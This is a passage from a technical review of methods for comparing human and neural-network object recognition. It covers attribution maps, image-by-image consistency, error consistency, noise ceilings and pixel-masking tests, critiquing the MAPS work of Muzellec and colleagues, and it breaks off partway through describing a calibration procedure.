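Even a perfect match in strategy would not guarantee matching maps. Take a linear observer of the kind Murray and Gold analysed, and suppose that a person and a network both work in exactly this way with exactly the same template. Here are three of the many pixels in an image that they have to classify as X or Y:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
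| Template | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Signal X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Classification image, up to scale | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient saliency | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Input times gradient, for signal X | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bubbles, before blurring and up to scale | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The classification image and gradient saliency agree because both recover the weights (gradient saliency takes absolute values, but all the weights here are positive). Input times gradient drops the black pixel. Bubbles keeps only pixel 1, the only pixel where X and Y differ. Over these three pixels, the person's Bubbles map and the network's gradient saliency have a correlation of −0.87, even though the two observers are identical. A click map would add another difference, because someone choosing what to show a partner would sensibly pick pixel 1 and ignore the heavy weight on pixel 2.

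The reverse error is also possible, where two maps correlate even though the observers use the pixels differently. Human click maps and many networks' maps favour the middle of the picture because photographers put objects there, and this shared bias alone produces a positive correlation.

An experimenter can test people and networks with the same procedure, as Bonnar and colleagues did with their program and Fel and colleagues did with their partly revealed photographs. A network can complete 36,000 Bubbles trials in minutes, but people would still have to complete trials for every new set of images, and the objection about redundant cues would apply to both. Alternatively, the experimenter can skip the human map and compare answers, provided that the answers to individual images are reliable enough to tell one observer from another.

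## Image-by-image accuracy as a measure that people and networks share

Comparing answers requires a task that people and networks can both do, and a score that means roughly the same thing for both. Muzellec and colleagues used photographs of ten kinds of object: apples, bears, birds, cars, chairs, dogs, elephants, people, planes and zebras. A photograph appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 100 milliseconds. The person then sees two pictures, one of the object in the photograph (the target) and one of another object from the list (the distractor), and clicks on the one that matches. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Because the two options appear only after the photograph has gone, people can't prepare by looking for a feature that separates them, such as the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a bear.

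Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, had used nearly the same task, but without the blank screen. They rendered 24 objects from 3D models, pasted them onto unrelated backgrounds and collected about 927,000 answers from 1,472 people.

### One number per image

For each image, the experimenter works out the share of correct answers against each of the nine distractors and averages the nine shares. Rajalingham and colleagues named this kind of image-level score B.I1. A network does not click on anything, but its class probabilities supply an equivalent. If it gives the target probability $p_t$ and distractor $j$ probability $p_j$, its score is

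$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\frac{p_t}{p_t+p_j}$$

Each term is the probability of the target when the other eight objects are excluded. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) gives this fraction explicitly, and Rajalingham and colleagues describe the same rescaling in words. Muzellec and colleagues write only that they estimate the network's probability of choosing the target over the distractors, presumably meaning the same thing.

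In this example, a photograph of a dog has 108 human answers, 12 for each distractor. Muzellec and colleagues collected at least 108 answers per whole photograph. The numbers below are invented. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.60.

| Distractor | People correct, out of 12 | Network's probability for the distractor | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 7 | 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.750 |
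| Zebra | 11 | 0.06 | 0.60 / 0.66 = 0.909 |
| Each of the other seven | 12 | 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.62 = 0.968 |

People score (7/12 + 11/12 + 7)/9 = 0.944 on this photograph and the network scores 0.937. Converting the network's probabilities to choices would give the dog all nine times and a score of 1, which would lose information about close calls.

Rajalingham and colleagues computed the original B.I1 as a sensitivity index rather than a plain percentage, using $d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false alarm rate})$, where $Z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. The hit rate is the share of correct answers to an image, and the false alarm rate is how often people chose that image's object when shown a different object. Subtracting the false alarm term corrects for people who choose "dog" whenever they are in doubt, which would raise the percentage correct for every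 dog photograph.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

An observer's scores on all the images make up its image-level accuracy pattern, and consistency is the correlation between two such patterns. Muzellec and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which replaces the scores with ranks. Suppose people score 0.99, 0.94, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 on five photographs, and a network scores 0.97, 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.60 on the same photographs. The two rankings differ only in the order of the third and fourth photographs. Without ties, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference in rank on each of the $n$ images, which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The network is less accurate than people on four of the five photographs, but this does not lower the correlation because only the ranks matter.

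Average accuracy ignores how the images rank in accuracy. On the hand-made cut-outs, which Muzellec and colleagues call their object-only control, people's accuracy was 0.93 but the consistency was only 0.38, so the high average doesn't show that the object alone contains everything people need.

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the presence of the object is a poor explanation of how people recognise it. However, cutting objects out could change which photographs are hard even if people take all their evidence from the object itself. A zebra in tall grass, for example, is hard to recognise partly because the viewer has to find it, and cutting it out removes that difficulty. The control shows that high accuracy does not guarantee high consistency, but it is weaker evidence that people rely on the background.

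### How much consistency the data allow

People's scores come from a limited number of answers, so repeating the experiment would give a somewhat different pattern. To measure this, Muzellec and colleagues divided the answers to each image randomly into halves, correlated the two resulting patterns, and averaged the correlation $r$ over 100 random divisions. Since each half contains only half of the answers, $r$ understates the reliability of the full data. The Spearman–Brown correction gives

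$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Let $\tau$ be the variance of the true scores across images and $\nu$ the variance that noise adds in the full data. Halving the number of answers doubles the noise variance, so $r = \tau/(\tau + 2\nu)$. The reliability of the full data is $\tau/(\tau+\nu)$, which equals $2r/(1+r)$.

The noise ceiling, the highest correlation to expect between patterns $a$ and $b$, is $\sqrt{R_a R_b}$, where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the reliabilities of the two patterns. If the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.70, the corrected reliability is 1.40/1.70 = 0.82. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer for the same image, so its reliability is 1 and the ceiling for comparing it with people is √0.82 = 0.91. A raw consistency of 0.53 would then be 58 percent of the maximum. Between two sets of human data with a reliability of 0.82 each, the ceiling is 0.82, so the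 same raw correlation would be a larger share of the maximum.

Rajalingham and colleagues divide their correlations by the ceiling, so a perfect copy of the human pattern should score 1. Muzellec and colleagues give the formula for the ceiling but don't state whether they divided by it. They report a reliability above 0.8 for every human data set, so the ceiling for the object-only control is at least 0.80. Noise in the answers therefore cannot explain a consistency of 0.38.

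Human patterns are also consistent across groups of people and experimental settings. In the 2018 work, the pattern from a separate group of five people had a correlation of 0.96 with that of the main group, after adjustment for noise and for the difficulty of each object. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports a correlation of 0.90 between human patterns from two different experimental settings.

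### Hard objects and hard images

An observer can agree with people about which objects are hard to recognize without agreeing about which photographs of a dog are hard. Rajalingham and colleagues separated the two by subtracting each object's average score from the scores of its images. When they compared only which pairs of objects were easy to confuse, every network in their study had a noise-adjusted consistency with people above 0.8. When they compared which images were difficult after the subtraction, the best network, Inception-v3, reached 0.62, while a group of five macaques reached 0.77.

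Muzellec and colleagues do not describe subtracting each object's average score from the scores of its images. In the 2018 data, differences between images of the same object accounted for 52 percent of the variance in human B.I1 scores, and differences between objects accounted for the other 48 percent. An observer that gave every image the average human score for its object would therefore correlate with people at √0.48, or about 0.69. If the variance for the photographs in the MAPS work divides similarly, a consistency of 0.53 could come entirely from shared difficulty with certain objects. Subtracting the object averages would show whether it does, without any new data.

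### What forty photographs can show

Consistency is also uncertain because it depends on which images the experimenter chose. The human experiments with altered photographs used only 40. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation $r$ is to transform it to $z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.164 for 40 images. A correlation of 0.40 becomes $z = 0.42$, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.75. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.63, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no relation to a fairly strong one.

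Muzellec and colleagues report a consistency of 0.38 for object-only images and 0.56 for Bubbles images, each with an error of 0.04. These errors are too small to include the choice of photographs, which alone contributes a standard error of roughly 0.14 to the first figure and 0.11 to the second. If the two correlations were independent, the difference between them would be about one standard error. Using the same photographs for both makes the comparison more precise, but the difference would be significant at the 5 percent level only if the object-only and Bubbles patterns correlated with each other at about 0.8 or higher. Bubbles images may therefore preserve the human pattern no better than object-only images do.

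### Comparing single answers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the malaria study of the same name), objected that image-by-image comparisons had pooled the participants first, and that correlation is not a suitable measure of agreement. Their alternative, error consistency, compares one observer's outcomes with another's, trial by trial. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Independent observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree by chance on a share $c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Error consistency is

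$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 84 images, $\kappa$ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for equally accurate observers, 0.5 is the expected $\kappa$ if one observer copies half of the other's outcomes and produces the rest independently.

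When accuracies differ, however, $\kappa$ has a lower maximum. Suppose a person is right on 75 percent of images and a network on 95 percent. Even if the network fails only where the person fails, they agree on at most 80 percent of images. Chance agreement is 72.5 percent, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.27. If one observer is always right, $\kappa$ is 0 whatever the other does.

Klein and colleagues also calculated how precise published values are by resampling the trials. In their simulations, the 95 percent interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials. They then reanalysed a well-known comparison of people with 52 networks. The reanalysis supported its main finding that people agree with each other more than with any network, but every network's interval overlapped its neighbours' in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75 percent and no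 higher than 90 percent.

The Spearman correlation suits MAPS because it does not automatically fall when masking an image makes everyone less accurate. It needs repeated answers from people to produce graded scores, and it cannot show whether any individual resembles the average. The warning about high accuracy also applies, because when nearly every photograph is easy, a few errors determine how the photographs rank.

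### Do more accurate networks match people better?

On 1,280 whole photographs, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 0.91 and a consistency with people of 0.53. Because there were so many images, the 95 percent interval for consistency is narrow, about 0.49 to 0.57. Muzellec and colleagues tested 11 networks and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and consistency. They take this as a sign that the more accurate networks share an overall strategy with people, although the same trend could arise if people and networks find the same objects difficult.

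Two larger studies found a similar trend. Rajalingham and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and image-level consistency across architectures, with the object averages removed. The correlation disappeared when they varied the training or inputs of a single architecture. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks and compared their confusions with human and monkey answers to 240 of the 2018 images. The match improved steadily with accuracy and with the computation $C$ used in training. Their fitted curve is $1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$, with $C$ in units of $10^{13}$ operations. It approaches a perfect match so slowly that halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation.

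They also found that the match to brain activity levelled off. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that the match still rises with accuracy, though with diminishing gains, so the plateau is in doubt. Either way, the match does not measure whether a network fails on the same photographs as people.

Results on error consistency are less encouraging. On line drawings, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) found no tendency for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy to make more humanlike errors. *LAION-C* (2025) found error consistency of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and networks on a new set of distorted images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four matched the error consistency between people. The best of these was Claude Opus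 4.6, a general-purpose model. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of just 0.38.

Part of that shortfall comes from the measure. People got about 75 percent of the silhouettes right in the original experiment, so the error consistency between people and a model that gets 95 percent right cannot exceed 0.27, as calculated above. Correcting for chance does not remove this limit, although Athreya and Malladi argue that it rules out such an artefact. Eighty images are also far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend. Still, some models with similar accuracy differed widely in error consistency, which the limit cannot explain.

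The match also depends on how sharp the images are. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) slightly blurred the images they gave to a network, without retraining it. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing about half of the gap to the level between people. They suggest that the blur imitates the human visual system, which loses fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. Muzellec and colleagues showed people their images for 100 milliseconds and don't mention blurring the networks' inputs, so ConvNeXt could use fine detail that people barely saw.

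Accuracy is probably a reasonable guide when choosing among older networks that vary from poor to good, as most of the 11 in the MAPS work do, but it is much less useful for models that already outperform people. Even the network most consistent with people may share its faults with the others in its group. Rajalingham and colleagues examined where Inception-v3 departed from the human pattern and found that networks with very different architectures shared about 70 percent of the explainable variance in those departures.

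## Turning attribution maps into masked images

Consistency on whole photographs shows whether two observers find the same photographs hard, but not which pixels they used. Muzellec and colleagues therefore repeat the test on masked images, which show only the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest. The percentage of pixels that stay visible is the pixel budget.

### The algorithm

The procedure needs a photograph, a network, an attribution method and a pixel budget of $p$ percent.

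1. Compute the attribution map.
2. Take the absolute value of every score.
3. Rescale the scores in each colour channel to run from 0 to 1.
4. Rank the scores and select the top $p$ percent.
5. Keep the selected pixels and paint the rest a uniform grey.

Pixel $i$ of the masked image is $x'_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,g$, where $g$ is the grey and $m_i$ is 1 if the pixel is selected and 0 otherwise. Muzellec and colleagues used 12 budgets between 1 and 50 percent. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a budget of 5 percent should keep about 2,509 of them, enough to fill a 50 by 50 square.

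A 5 percent mask may show more than 2,509 pixels, depending on how step 4 handles the colour channels. A colour image has three values per pixel and so does its map, which makes 150,528 scores. The paper specifies the top $p$ percent of pixels "across channels", which is ambiguous. One reading is to merge the three scores into one per pixel before ranking, which would keep exactly 2,509 pixels. Another is to rank all 150,528 scores, take the top 7,526 and show a pixel if any of its three scores is among them. This would show between 2,509 and 7,526 pixels, depending on how often the channels agree, so a nominal budget of 5 percent could be as high as 15 percent. A Bubbles map has only one value per pixel, so its budget is exact. If Muzellec and colleagues followed the second reading, the network's masks showed more pixels than the Bubbles masks in their comparison at nominally equal budgets.

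Rescaling each channel separately can also change the order of the scores. Suppose the red scores run from 0 to 10 and the blue ones from 0 to 2. A red score of 4 becomes 0.4 and a blue score of 1 becomes 0.5, so the blue score now ranks higher.

Taking absolute values makes sense for gradients. If brightening a dog's black nose would lower the "dog" score, the gradient there is negative, but the nose is still evidence for a dog. For other methods, a negative score can mean that the pixel counted against the answer, and step 2 keeps those pixels too. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of reading negative scores on their logical tasks. Absolute values worked best for integrated gradients and deconvolution, but setting negative scores to 0 worked better for feature permutation. Using one rule for all 12 methods therefore probably puts some at a disadvantage.

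A smoothed-gradient saliency map can depend on whether the gradients' signs are removed before or after averaging. A pixel whose gradient is +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half averages to 0 with signs and to 3 without them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) compared averaging plain gradients with averaging squared ones. They removed the top-ranked 90 percent of pixels from bird photographs and trained new networks on what remained, so a good ranking should lead to low accuracy. Accuracy was 65 percent with plain averaging, 38 percent when they removed pixels at random and 12 percent with squared gradients. Muzellec and colleagues take absolute values of the finished map, but they don't specify whether the gradients still had signs when they averaged them.

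A masked image depends only on how a method ranks the pixels, so masking removes differences of scale between methods. Al-Ghetaa introduced masks because some methods gave scores from −1 to 1 and others from 0 to 250, so distances between their raw maps meant little. He measured the improvement with a score he called sharpness, the share of images for which two methods' results on the same photograph are closer to each other than to results on other photographs. Sharpness rose from 0.68 for raw maps to 0.99 for masked images with half of the pixels visible.

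Most of that rise would probably have occurred with any masks, because two masked versions of a photograph both contain its pixels. Take two random masks that each show half of the pixels, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared difference between a pixel and the grey fill. For a single photograph, the two masked images differ only where one mask shows a pixel and the other hides it. This happens for half of the pixels, so the average squared difference is $\sigma^2/2$. For two unrelated photographs, the quarter of pixels shown by both masks also differ, which adds $2\sigma^2 \times \tfrac14$ and brings the total to $\sigma^2$. Random masks would score very well on sharpness, so the measure can't show that masked images capture explanations better than raw maps do.

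### Keeping the important pixels or removing them

A positive mask keeps only the top-ranked pixels, to test whether they are sufficient for the observer to do the task. A negative mask removes only those pixels, to test whether they are necessary. Alghetaa and colleagues made both kinds in 2024.

The two tests can give different answers because photographs contain redundant evidence. For example, a map might select an elephant's trunk when the ears are the only other useful part.

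| | Observer who needs either part | Observer who needs both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mask, only the trunk visible | correct | guesses |
| Negative mask, only the trunk hidden | correct | guesses |

The trunk is sufficient but not necessary for an observer who can use either part alone, and necessary but not sufficient for an observer who needs both.

Muzellec and colleagues describe their procedure as a test of both sufficiency and necessity, although the 2025 experiments use only positive masks. When few pixels are visible and removing some of them lowers accuracy, those pixels mattered to an observer who could see almost nothing else. The observer might not have needed them when viewing the whole photograph.

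Alghetaa and colleagues dropped negative masks because positive ones better recovered known similarities between networks' maps. Positive masks probably did better because a negative mask with a 15 percent cutoff still shows 85 percent of the photograph, so nearly every image stays easy and accuracy hardly varies.

Negative masks have an advantage when the aim is to tell attribution methods apart. Hooker and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs with only 10 percent of the pixels visible. These are the accuracies, in percent:

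| Pixels left visible | Random ranking | Gradient saliency | Squared smoothed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent (higher is better) | 63.6 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| Bottom 10 percent (lower is better) | 63.5 | 66.8 | 11.1 |

The squared smoothed gradient looks no better than chance when judged by the pixels it keeps, but far better than the other two when judged by the pixels it removes. Hooker and colleagues concluded that keeping pixels is a poor way to distinguish between methods. This is a concern for MAPS, which ranks methods using only positive masks. However, the networks in Hooker's study had been trained on masked photographs, so networks that have only seen whole photographs may show larger differences.

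### What the accuracy curve should look like

If a map ranks pixels well, lowering the budget from 50 percent first removes pixels that the network hardly used. Accuracy should stay almost level until the budget is too small to include the useful pixels, then fall towards chance, which is 50 percent in a task with two options. Muzellec and colleagues found this pattern for many pairs of network and method.

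They take the shape as confirmation that the masks' effect comes from the content of the map and not from "generic pixel loss". A map unrelated to the network would not tend to spare the useful pixels, so accuracy should start to fall sooner. How much sooner has to be measured, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a photograph can lose many of them at random and remain recognisable. In the retrained networks of Hooker and colleagues, random removal alone produced nearly a plateau, with ImageNet accuracy at 72.7 percent when 10 percent of pixels were removed, 69.1 percent when half were removed and 63.5 percent when 90 percent were removed.

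A plateau is good evidence only if it extends to smaller budgets than the plateau for random masks. Muzellec and colleagues don't describe any random masks. They compare attribution methods at the same budget, which tests whether one ranking beats another but not whether either beats chance.

Choosing a single budget in advance is also hard. In the thesis, Al-Ghetaa looked at the images and chose the top 15 percent because it seemed to preserve enough context. This ensures that a person can make sense of the images, but a different cutoff might have ranked the methods differently.

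### Silhouettes and phase scrambling

When a map selects most of a bird and the rest of the image is filled with plain grey, the visible region has the outline of a bird. An observer may recognise the outline without using the colours and textures inside it. The map has selected the right region in that case, but the observer's accuracy overstates how useful the selected pixels are in themselves.

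Al-Ghetaa acknowledges this problem and writes that phase-scrambled backgrounds would have been better than grey. Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different widths and directions. Each wave has an amplitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Phase scrambling keeps the amplitudes and randomises the phases, producing a cloudy texture with as much coarse and fine detail as a photograph but no objects. A cut-out stands out less against this texture than against flat grey.

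He repeated the network part of the study with scrambled backgrounds, using maps from VGG-16 and treating ResNet-50 as the closed system. The error bars shrank and the general pattern stayed the same. He could not afford to repeat the human part, but suggests that scrambled backgrounds would have made its results less noisy too.

The rerun is some evidence that grey silhouettes did not produce the network results, though it covers only one pair of networks. It also used the same scrambled template for every image, and sharp photograph fragments still have visible edges against a cloudy texture. There is no evidence either way for people, and the 2025 experiments went back to uniform grey.

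### Pictures that no network has trained on

Networks learn from whole photographs, and a few thousand coloured pixels on a grey field are unlike anything in the training set. A network that fails on such an image may lack the evidence it needs, or it may respond erratically to unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues showed that the second effect can be large. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. Networks trained from scratch on the altered images reached 63.5 percent, so most of the information needed was still there.

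Vision transformers have a version of this problem because they cut an image into patches and let every patch influence every other, so blank patches affect how the network processes the visible ones. Deleting or zeroing the masked patches doesn't help. *ConEx* (2026) reports that this disrupts the attention patterns a transformer has learned and makes its internal representation of the image unstable.

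A bias shared by two networks would distort the comparison in MAPS, but a loss of accuracy that affected all images equally would not. For example, if both networks tend to label speckles on grey as "bird", both will do well on masked birds and badly on masked chairs. Their accuracy patterns will then correlate even if they use different parts of whole photographs.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) fills the hidden patches from another image instead of with grey. Its test picture contains a dog and a cat, and the network gives each label a score of about 8. On the replacement image, the scores for the two labels differ by no more than 0.01. This filling gives the network more natural input than grey does, but it was tested on only one picture. With ten object categories, the replacement image would also have to be neutral between all ten.

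### Retraining, and what it measures

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a general test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It masks every photograph in the training and test sets, trains new networks on the masked training set, and measures how far their accuracy falls. Because the new networks are trained on images that contain the fill, the drop in accuracy should reflect missing information. On this test, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random.

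But the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. An artificial example in the same paper, meant to show why retraining is necessary, also shows what it can miss. Each data point has 16 features. Four of them contain a weak signal $z$ that determines the label, and all 16 contain varying amounts of one shared noise term $\eta$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

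The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero outside the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features.

They treat the early fall as an error of the test, but the fitted model does use the 12 features. These features contain no signal, but they do contain $\eta$, so the model subtracts them to cancel the noise in the other four. Removing them damages this model, while a new model can learn to cancel the noise from the four informative features alone. Retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the pixels, whereas the test without retraining measures what the existing network depends on, mixed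 with its reaction to unfamiliar input.

MAPS has to use the existing network because a retrained one might have a different strategy, and people cannot be retrained in the same way. It therefore has to use unfamiliar images and check their effects in other ways.

### How the shape of a mask reveals the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map selects pixels on the object's side. Removing them all erases the object but leaves a grey hole on that side, and a retrained network can learn the answer from the hole's position.

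With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the masked image, they split the information about the class as follows:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is everything the masked image reveals about the class. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is what a test of the map should measure. $I(C;M)$ is what the shape of the mask reveals. The last term is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known. A uniform fill makes the missing pixels easy to identify, so this term is close to zero and nearly all of $I(C;M)$ counts towards the result. In the left-or-right example, the masked image shows none of the object but still reveals the full bit, because the mask contributes 1 bit, the visible pixels contribute 0 bits and nothing is subtracted.

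The effect is large in real photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, without the pixel values. It reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that is hard to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations together, then add a little noise to hide the regularity. They ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first and, separately, by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a uniform fill and 0.61 with the new one. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary,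 because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this fill relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses it for images, as a check on standard removal tests, because information can leak through the shape of the mask. The choice of fill does not always matter. *ConEx* tried several masking strategies, and the differences between methods varied by less than 2 percent.

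The new fill would create a different problem for MAPS. If 5 percent of the pixels are visible and scattered evenly, averaging between them reconstructs a blurred version of the whole photograph, with about as much detail as a 50 by 50 thumbnail. People would easily recognise many objects in it, including parts that the map had ranked last.

Schwenke and Atzmueller found leakage even in logical tasks, where the inputs are truth values and a mask has no visible outline. They hid every input that scored no higher than the top-scoring irrelevant input, and trained new networks on what was left. They knew the rule behind each task, so they could calculate how often the visible inputs determine the answer. The new networks were right more often than that, by an average of 22 percentage points for integrated gradients and 34 for deconvolution. The gaps were still 14 and 17 points after allowing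 for educated guesses about the hidden inputs, so the networks must have learned something from which inputs were hidden.

Such a code can arise unintentionally. Suppose the answer is "true" only if two inputs are both true, and a method gives high scores to both inputs when the answer is "true" but to only one otherwise. The number of visible inputs then reveals the answer, whatever their values.

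### Which of these problems affect people

Learning an arbitrary link between masks and classes takes many labelled examples. The people in the MAPS experiments had no training on masked images, and the 2024 experiments gave them no feedback, so they had little chance to learn that, say, zebras tend to produce denser masks than cars. The networks in MAPS could not learn this either, because Muzellec and colleagues trained only their last layers, on whole photographs. The 80 percent that Rong and colleagues found is what a network can extract from masks after training on them, so it probably overstates the leakage in MAPS by a wide margin.

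People can recognise silhouettes without learning anything new because they already know what birds and planes look like. They recognised about three quarters of the objects in the black silhouettes that Athreya and Malladi later used to test models. Outlines are even more useful in the MAPS task because it offers only two options, so an elongated shape with wings is enough to choose a plane over an apple.

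Unfamiliar images affect people differently from networks. People often see objects partly hidden by leaves or fences, though they seldom see isolated pixels on grey. They can also get used to odd pictures over a session, while a network with fixed weights cannot. A network and a person may therefore use the same parts of whole photographs but disagree on masked images because the network handles grey badly.

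The mask can also contain information about the correct answer that the network did not use. Muzellec and colleagues describe the maps in terms of both the output class score and the network's decision, which leaves unclear which class a map explains when the network is wrong. If a network classifies a bear as a dog, a map for the "dog" score selects the evidence for that mistake, but a map for the "bear" score uses the correct label to select pixels. Masks based on the correct label could help people on the very photographs that the network misclassifies.

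### Scattered pixels and solid regions

Two masks with the same budget can look very different. If 2,509 pixels are scattered evenly over a 224 by 224 image, they lie about 4.5 pixels apart and give a faint impression of the entire scene. The same number of pixels gathered into one disc shows only a single region, 57 pixels across, in full detail. From a distance or at a glance, the scattered pixels blend with the grey and the photograph's contrast drops to about a twentieth, while the disc keeps its full contrast.

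Attribution methods produce different kinds of masks. Raw gradients are speckled, so their masks consist of scattered pixels. Occlusion scores whole patches, and if each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, 5 percent of the image is just under ten patches. Comparing two methods therefore partly means comparing the shapes of their masks.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) demonstrates the effect in a retraining test. Its method scored slightly below two others that produce smoother maps, and smoothing its maps was enough to close the gap. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy began to fall only after 70 percent of the pixels were removed, perhaps because scattered removal leaves a similar neighbour beside almost every missing pixel.

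The same concern applies to the comparison with Bubbles. Muzellec and colleagues blurred the Bubbles maps before selecting pixels and softened the edges of the visible regions, whereas the network's masks have hard edges and can consist of single pixels. Human accuracy could differ between the two kinds of mask because of where the visible pixels are, how they are arranged or how sharp the edges are. Fel and colleagues avoided scattered fragments by growing the visible region outwards from its most important pixel.

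### Controls with equal area and matched shape

Hooker and colleagues used two rankings that ignore the network. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges. Masks made from these rankings cover the same area as the map's masks. But random masks are more scattered than most maps, and edge masks consist of thin lines, so outperforming them doesn't prove that a map highlights the right places.

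A better control would rotate each mask by half a turn about the centre of the image. This changes which pixels the mask covers but preserves its area, the size of its fragments and their distance from the centre, where photographers tend to put objects. The rotated mask will still cover part of a centred object, which makes this control demanding. A map that beats it highlights something more specific than the middle of the image.

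Rotation also turns any silhouette upside down, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either the useful pixels or the outline. To separate these, an experimenter could keep the original mask and paint the visible region a single dark colour, leaving only the outline. If people's accuracy pattern on these silhouettes matched the pattern on whole photographs as closely as their pattern on ordinary masked images does, the contents of the selected pixels would have added nothing to the match.

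With 40 photographs, six budgets and 36 responses per image, as in the human experiment of Muzellec and colleagues, each control would take 8,640 trials. An experimenter could run an easier check without human participants by training a network on only the masks of the 1,400 training photographs and testing it on the masks of the 200 test photographs. Accuracy near 10 percent, which is chance for ten categories, would suggest that the masks reveal little about the class. High accuracy would make the human controls much more urgent, though it would not prove that people use the outlines.

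Comparing two attribution methods also requires matching. Blurring both maps by the same amount before ranking would make their fragments more similar in size. If one method's advantage disappeared after the blur, the advantage probably came from smoothness rather than from selecting better locations.

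## Calibrating the test on pairs of networks

Masked images let an experimenter compare two observers through their answers alone, but similar answers need not mean similar attribution maps. Muzellec and colleagues therefore calibrated the test on networks before showing any masked images to people. They ranked the attribution methods using only one network's behaviour, then checked whether that network's attribution maps gave the same ranking.

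They reasoned that if two networks use the same parts of a photograph, an attribution method should give similar maps for both. Hiding the pixels ranked low in one map should then affect both networks in the same way, image by image. If a method gives very different maps for the two networks, its masks will keep pixels that one network uses and the other doesn't, and the networks' accuracy patterns should diverge. The methods with the most similar maps should therefore produce the most similar accuracy patterns.

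Kadir (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, tested networks on images containing only the features selected by another network's maps. Accuracy was stable when the two architectures were similar and fell slightly between a transformer and a convolutional network. Features selected using one network's maps can therefore be useful to another network. The calibration has to show, more specifically, that networks behave more similarly as their maps become more similar.

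### The procedure

The calibration starts with a network that plays the closed system, for example ResNet-50.

1. Find the open network whose accuracy pattern on whole photographs correlates best with that of the closed network. For ResNet-50, this was VGG19, with a consistency of 0.74.
2. For each attribution method, compute the maps of both networks and measure how similar they are.
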